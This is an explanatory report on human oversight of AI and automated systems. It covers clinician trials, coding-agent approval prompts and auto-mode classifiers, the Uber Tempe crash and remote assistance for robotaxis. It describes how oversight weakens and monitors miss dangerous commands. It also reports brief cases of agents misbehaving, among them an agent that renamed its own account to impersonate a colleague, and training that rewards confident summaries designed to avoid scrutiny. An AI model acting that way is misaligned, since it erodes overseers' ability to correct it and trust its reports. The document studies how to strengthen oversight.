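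Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw no warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

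This is encouraging, because an organisation can add a second machine check without asking people to concentrate harder. But half the cases contained an error, so the warnings were relevant far more often than they would be with a good AI. If a light turned red mostly for correct answers, physicians might learn to ignore it. The warning also can't help with mistakes that all the models share.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

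People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A designer can try to prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. For instance, the approver might have to record a decision first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such steps with 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

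When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing steps, participants followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. Participants with no AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. Deciding before seeing the suggestion worked no better than the other forcing steps.

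Forcing did not improve the overall results either. Participants picked the right ingredient for 57% of meals with forcing and 56% without it. They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done a little worse when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. In the formula, forcing seems to have raised *f* as well as *c*. It therefore suits work where missing an AI error does much more harm than making a needless change.

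A randomised trial of diagnosis found no clear advantage in deciding first. It followed a disappointing earlier result by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians in that earlier study scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

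In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. They tested it with 70 clinicians on written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it.

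The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Because the trial planted no errors in the AI's answers, it gives little idea of which order is safer when the AI is badly wrong. Guarding against such errors is the main reason for asking people to decide first.

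Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A designer who wants two independent opinions should record the person's judgement where the AI can't see it.

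The approver also needs to find out which decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from outcomes. Those that did report outcomes showed somewhat better combined performance, though the evidence is tentative. For the window estimator, this would mean hearing about every window that didn't fit and which quote caused it.

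### Reviewing only some outputs

If an estimator costs £20 an hour to employ, checking 1,000 quotes at 15 minutes each costs £5,000. We have seen that full approval saves £4,800 on remade windows but wastes £990 on second surveys, so it would leave the company about £1,190 worse off.

Suppose instead that a simple rule, such as flagging unusual window sizes, picks out 200 quotes that contain seven of the ten errors. The error rate among them is 3.5%, just above the estimator's break-even point. Checking only these quotes saves £3,360 on windows and costs £1,000 in wages and about £190 in second surveys, so the company ends up about £2,170 better off. The benefit depends on how well the rule finds errors. If it picked 200 quotes at random, they would contain only two errors on average and the company would lose money.

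Selective review is dangerous if the AI flags only its low-confidence outputs, because nobody would read any errors it made with high confidence. The organisation should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many errors they contain.

A large medical trial, MASAI, tested a cautious form of selection in Sweden's breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

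*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
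|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, about what one would expect if one mammogram in eight went to a second reader.

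AusDoc's headline is too strong, however, because the researchers did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse than standard screening, and they succeeded.

MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader. It doesn't show that hospitals can safely leave low-risk mammograms unread, because a radiologist still looked at every one. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's risk scores from the effect of its marks on the images. The radiologists were reading the mammograms themselves, which is a more active job than approving a finished report.

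The most uncertain cases are sometimes better handled without AI. Afroogh and colleagues discuss work by Dai and Singh, who favoured AI as an initial screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion after a specialist for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, Dai and Singh found it better not to use AI at all.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can interrupt a person repeatedly for approval to run a command or change a file. The person who must check each request is also the one who wants the work finished. Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them. They also describe experienced developers taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code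 is correct if it passes its tests.

An approval rate is poor evidence of whether this has happened. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are bad. A perfect approver accepts 95% of all requests. The approver in our earlier example, who misses 40% of the bad requests and refuses 2% of the good ones, accepts 95.1%, so a company that looked only at approval rates couldn't tell the two apart.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long each review takes. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer for complicated requests than for simple ones, reviewers may be paying less attention. People also get faster as they learn, so whether they catch a seeded error is more direct evidence.

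The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting limits within which an agent may act freely, letting software check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and grouping related changes into a batch for a person to review. A batch shows how the changes fit together, which separate prompts don't show. But they haven't tested batch review, and it comes too late for irreversible actions.

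Approval may also come late for ordinary mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical run, the error occurred 18% of the way through and became visible much later. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

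A prompt to approve that message would have looked harmless, but a prompt before any change to a user account would have given a person a chance to stop the agent at its first wrong move. This suggests reserving individual prompts for actions that are hard to undo or outside the task, and reviewing routine changes in batches.

A person could also approve the agent's plan before the agent starts, early enough to prevent many mistakes if they read it critically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to encourage critical reading. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, and some of the drafts contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth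 was asked to do neither.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group accepted the most, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than the group with no questions. The adjusted analysis also reversed which tasks were easiest, so a coding mistake may explain why the raw and adjusted results conflict. Until someone resolves this conflict, the experiment isn't good evidence that such questions work better than a plain approval button. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not produce the best results.

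### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues see approval fatigue as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer." As that ability declines, the person approves more quickly and checks less.

They add that this could affect the AI too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's responses. If tired approvers accept any confident summary that is easy to skim, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which give the next approver even less reason to look closely.

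The argument is plausible, but there is still little direct evidence for it. That evidence includes developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows whether an approver catches fewer errors after a year in the job.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that approving an agent's actions is harder than judging search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. Only studies that follow approvers over time could settle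 whether they can.

They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. But they point out that using an explanation takes the same skills that are weakening, and that explanations can be wrong. No interface can make up for an exhausting shift or an approver who doesn't know the work. The mixed results on explanations in the two meta-analyses fit their view.

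The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that no one has demonstrated such AI, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if people prefer agreeable answers to ones that invite scrutiny. The approval formula supports this objection more than they do. When an AI makes very few mistakes, an ordinary approver can add more errors than they remove, even if the AI is far from perfect. It may then be sensible to stop requiring approval for every low-stakes, reversible output. Approval can still be worthwhile at a very low error rate if a single missed error could be disastrous.

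None of the trials in this section measured how approving AI outputs affects a person's skill. Most compared performance with and without AI over a session, while MASAI tracked outcomes for the women screened and not how well the radiologists could read without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. The closest evidence comes from doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI after a period of using it, and it concerns the value of manual practice.

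Deciding before seeing the AI's answer might help approvers preserve their skill, because they still do the work themselves. In Everett and colleagues' trial, deciding first took about a minute longer per case and produced no clear loss in the overall score. An organisation could ask for it on a fraction of cases as practice, even if it doesn't improve accuracy on them.

The loss of skill would also reduce accuracy. Suppose an approver who catches 60% of errors gradually slips to 30% but still spoils only 2% of correct outputs. The break-even AI error rate rises from 3.2% to about 6.3%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, approval used to lower the error rate to 3.9% but now raises it to 5.4%. The approval rate also rises, from 95.1% to 96.6%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the AI.

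## Human on the loop: a person supervises and can stop the system

Supervision avoids the main drawback of approval, which is that every output waits for someone to read it. But a bad output goes ahead unless the supervisor notices it and steps in before it does harm.

### Live supervision, later review and limits set in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of supervision by when it happens, and the hotel can use all of them. The clerk who freezes prices when an alarm goes off supervises live, a colleague who checks last week's rates reviews them later, and a manager who blocks all prices below £80 sets a limit in advance.

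Only the clerk watching live can rescue a booking that is going wrong in a way nobody foresaw. The colleague's review changes how the system handles later bookings. The manager's limit can stop a booking in progress, such as a room priced at £1.50, even at three in the morning when everyone is asleep. But it would let through a £400 suite priced at £85, because the manager set the limit with a different mistake in mind.

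People who review decisions later can sometimes repair harm they were too late to prevent. The hotel can refund an overcharged guest a week afterwards, though it can't resell last night's room. Reviewers also have time to think and can compare many cases, so later review is the better way to find a slow drift in prices.

Baum and Laux suggest that limits may still work for AI agents that act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to correct them as they go. In their account, somebody must be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. A hotel that relies on a price floor therefore still needs the weekly review to find out when the floor is wrong.

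A live supervisor who does not intervene may be doing the job well. Baum and Laux point out that an attentive person who lets a good output pass has no effect on it, but would have stopped a bad one. To an employer, that person looks much like someone who isn't paying attention.

### From noticing a failure to being in control

To intervene live, a supervisor has to detect that something is wrong, regain an understanding of the situation, decide what to do and do it. Takeover time includes all four steps.

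In a typical experiment on driver takeovers, a person sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or using a phone, until a signal tells them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, or if the signal included a sound or vibration.

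Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, so a short takeover time partly reflects how little time the experimenters allowed. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), let 26 drivers take over without an emergency. Their takeover times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26 seconds.

Most of these measurements stop when the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, but regaining steady control takes longer. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 45 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 35 seconds.

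A driver who grabs the wheel at once acts before they understand the situation again. The Air France pilot also took the controls almost immediately, and the crew still couldn't work out what was happening. An organisation that times its own takeovers should therefore measure the time until the person is doing the job properly. For the window estimator, that is the time until a correct quote is ready, not until the file is open.

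### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

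| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system registers an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert |
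| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

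Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also limited how hard the system could brake. If braking within that limit couldn't prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that the system couldn't, but the system gave her no useful warning of them.

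The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times with the automation on. That night she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

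The investigators also held Uber responsible for failing to manage a predictable loss of attention. The company had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from each car, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. The second operator had also served as an extra observer and a reminder to do the job. The NTSB noted that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so operators can become less watchful as the car becomes safer.

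Earlier in the same drive, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own collision warning, which Uber switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, this warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have been too late for another three-second takeover, though the operator might have reacted faster in an emergency.

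Volvo's automatic brakes, which Uber had also switched off, would probably have helped more. They prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results fit Bainbridge's advice that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

Uber had switched off these systems because their radars used the same frequencies as its own, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used a different radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on. It also brought back the second operator. New cameras sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, but they cannot detect whether the driver understands what they see.

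### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how remote assistants support the company's driverless robotaxis. When a car's software meets something it can't resolve, it sends a request, and an assistant answers with information or advice that the software can reject. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

The Tempe operator did not react in time to prevent a crash. Remote assistance removes that time pressure as long as the car can keep itself safe while it waits, because a takeover that lasts 26 seconds then causes a delay rather than a crash. Gerardo Interiano, a senior vice president at the driverless truck company Aurora, describes this requirement in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck must make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

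Remote assistants can help only if the car detects that it is in difficulty and requests help. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian without treating this as a problem, so a car with the same software would probably not have asked a remote assistant for help. The company must find mistakes that produce no request through testing and later review.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some cars were parked. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride. The true figure may be much lower, because assistants also spend time waiting for requests.

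The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Several disclosed how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo gave typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures leave out the time a remote assistant needs to open the request and understand the scene, which is likely to be far longer.

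Assistants can also introduce errors, just as an approver can spoil a correct output. NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, even though the companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 12 minutes between interventions, and each intervention takes 3 minutes. While one robot runs unattended, its supervisor has time to help four others, so one person can apparently look after five:

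12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. The calculation works only if the robots need help one after another, but in practice their requests will overlap. Each robot needs help for 3 minutes out of every 15, or a fifth of the time. If the five do so independently, the chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 26% of the time.

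Even 26% is optimistic, because it assumes that each intervention starts as soon as a robot needs it. If one supervisor handles the robots one at a time, a queue can build up. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which running times and intervention times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with means of 12 and 3 minutes.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Two or more robots need help | Average wait |
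|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% of the time | 8% of the time | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 21% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 38% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 3.7 minutes |

With five robots, the wait is 3.7 minutes, even though the supervisor's workload alone might suggest some slack. Whether that wait matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime. It may be acceptable if the robot has parked itself on a pavement, but it would be too long for the hotel, where a mispriced room does harm within three minutes.

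If two supervisors share ten robots, the average wait falls from 3.7 minutes to about 2.6, because one can take a request while the other is busy. But both then have to know all ten robots and their routes.

The intervention time must include the time the supervisor needs to understand a robot they haven't been watching. If that adds one minute to each intervention, the simple formula gives 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4 robots instead of five. Better automation raises the number by lengthening the time between interventions. With 57 minutes between three-minute interventions, the formula gives 20 robots, but the supervisor will know much less about what each one has been doing and may take longer to understand it.

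Requests are also often linked, because a closed road, a network failure or a faulty software update can stop every robot at once. If one person spends three minutes on each of five robots, the last one waits 12 minutes. Hiring enough people for such days would leave many of them idle the rest of the time, so it is usually better to ensure the robots can wait safely.

### AI agents: from approving steps to interrupting

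Many users of coding agents move from approval to supervision on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

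Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, rather than simply giving up on oversight.

The figures partly support this, because a person has to be paying some attention to interrupt. But users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Most interruptions weren't rescues. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption rates also don't show how many of the other 91% of turns needed an interruption.

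Live supervision becomes less realistic as turns get longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch closely for that long, so they probably supervise long runs largely after the work is done.

Like a robotaxi, the agent can also stop and ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

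In August 2026 Anthropic made supervision the default on most of its non-enterprise plans. In this setting, called auto mode, the user no longer approves each step. Instead, a classifier (a separate AI check) examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

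Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so approval fatigue seems to have played a part.

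The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let agents run longer. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting their own code might do better. But the gap is so large that ordinary approval prompts look like weak protection against dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

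The experiment compared the classifier with approvers and did not test supervisors. Nobody measured how often a person watching an agent in auto mode would notice one of the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The supervisor would have to catch these commands, with even less reason to expect them.

### Eight tutors reviewing an AI assistant

Reviewing an AI's conversations afterwards avoids the time pressure of live supervision, but the work can be dull and discouraging. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises in 2,493 interactions, too many for anyone to watch live. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on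 how the assistant should have behaved.

The tutors were satisfied with how much freedom they had, and most found the workload manageable. Their main complaint was that the reviews were repetitive, which they described as boring, tedious and "like a chore". They mentioned the reviews less and less in their weekly meetings.

They also couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. One tutor objected that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since helping students was the point of the job.

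After the first workshop with the tutors, Faas and colleagues made six changes, which the tutors used for about the last three weeks:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases, but still found the work repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
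| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct help, but students couldn't reply |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors still doubted that their reviews had a lasting effect |

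After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth rated it the same. But all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice how isolated the task still was. The study had only eight people and no comparison group, so it is unclear what caused either change.

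The tutors also wanted a shared standard for what counted as a mistake, which a better screen could not provide and somebody in charge of the course had to supply. One tutor realised that they had criticised something in one chat and then judged it the opposite way in another. Without a shared standard, the corrections an organisation collects from several reviewers may reflect the reviewers' disagreements.

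Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's explanations, which made the reviews feel more worthwhile. Faas and colleagues warn that learning from the assistant could make it harder to judge it independently. A reviewer who has learnt how to explain a statistical test from the assistant's explanations may not notice what those explanations leave out.

The study did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's errors after the changes, but it gives employers a good reason to show reviewers what happened to their corrections. For instance, the window company could send each reviewer a monthly list of the quoting rules that changed because of their reports.

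### What a supervisor needs from the interface

A supervisor can step in only if the interface supports each part of the intervention. The Tempe car's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement and let the operator record unusual events, but it didn't prepare her for what was about to happen.

She first needed to know the **state** of the system, including any uncertainty in its output. The software had changed its classification of an object ahead several times within three seconds. Displaying every change would overwhelm a driver, but a simple signal that the software couldn't identify something near the car's path might have drawn her eyes to the road. The equivalent in an office is to mark the figure that the AI guessed, rather than attach a general warning to the whole document.

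The supervisor also needs to see what the system plans to do, so that they can object before it acts. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian. A coding agent likewise needs to show what it will do next and which files it will touch. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a plan.

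The system's limits should be clear to the supervisor before work starts and again when the system approaches one. An operator who knows that the software does not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk can watch for them. A general reminder to stay alert does not help the operator know what to watch for.

A warning has to come early enough for a supervisor who is slow to take over, but earlier warnings rest on less evidence, so more of them are false. Suppose the hotel's system makes 5,000 price changes a day and an early alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, or 50 a day. If real failures occur once a week and the alarm catches 90% of them, the clerk will see almost 400 false alarms for each correct one.

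The hotel can avoid this problem by letting an early, uncertain alarm trigger a minor automatic precaution. The system could hold a suspicious price for a minute and call the clerk only if a second check also fails. A car could ease off the accelerator when it can't identify an object. The precaution gives the person more time, and a false alarm does little harm.

Finally, the **stop control** must leave the system in a safe state. In the Uber car, pressing a red knob, braking or steering switched off the automation at once. This left the operator with a moving car, which is safe only if she is ready to drive it. If a hotel clerk freezes prices while a room is mistakenly listed at £1.50, the room stays on sale at that price, so the button should restore the last correct prices. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in both places and others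 in neither, so its stop control should finish or undo the current step first.

A stopped vehicle may still be in danger if it is blocking traffic. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph until it is out of the travel lane. Waymo said it had never done this outside training.

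## Rotated manual practice: regular work without the AI

Approvers and supervisors do less and less of the work they have to judge. With rotated manual practice, they do some of it themselves on a schedule.

A short spell of manual work during a shift can restore the attention of someone who has been watching a machine, while regular unaided work over months can preserve a skill. One schedule won't necessarily do both. Ten minutes at the controls may make an operator more alert, but it won't teach her to diagnose a fault she last saw a year ago. An estimator who works without the AI every March may still know how to read a survey in October, but may be too bored by then to read it carefully.

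### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people better monitors. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine readings and sometimes failed. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at detecting the failures.

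In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine readings for ten minutes and then gave them back to the automation. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did this. The remaining participants left the automation on throughout. Both groups that had manual periods detected significantly more failures afterwards.

The manual spell probably restored the participants' attention rather than a lost skill, because people are unlikely to lose a skill in 40 minutes. It may also have taught them what a failing engine looks like. They improved after doing the task they had been monitoring. Other manual work was not enough, because they were already doing two other jobs by hand when they missed the failures. A hotel clerk who supervises room rates would therefore probably gain more from setting a few rates herself than from answering the phone for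 ten minutes.

The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. A similar experiment with 60 participants in 2013 found no significant benefit. An employer should therefore try short manual spells on some shifts first and compare how many failures people notice with and without them.

### What pilots forget

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on how skills survive automation, because they have used autopilots for decades and simulators can test what they can still do without one. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had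 become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for four months. They also have to check what the automation does, which might be enough to keep their skills fresh. To test this, Casner and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed different parts of the automation.

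Pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. During the descent towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on. In the two hand-flown conditions they missed 15% and 23%, but these differences could have been due to chance. They left the assigned course only once in 96 hand-flown attempts. They struggled more in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

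Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally follows the whole route for them. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly and flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that Casner and colleagues recorded. The common problem was that pilots failed to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came next.

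The researchers also broke three instruments, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
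| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they had more trouble judging what it was and correcting it in time. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, even though the cockpit had a working one. The airspeed failure resembled the start of the Air France accident. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as the Air France pilot should have done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

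Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others, perhaps because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when everything was automated and 7% when they flew without the autopilot or its guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the automation did and so had lost practice at doing it themselves. With 16 pilots, the correlations are imprecise, and easily distracted people may perform worse in any simulator.

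Casner and colleagues also had no earlier test results for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each pilot had lost. They did find that skilled professionals perform poorly at tasks they no longer practise. Their finding on hand-flying agrees with 2010 work by Ebbatson and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe as finding pilots rusty rather than dangerous.

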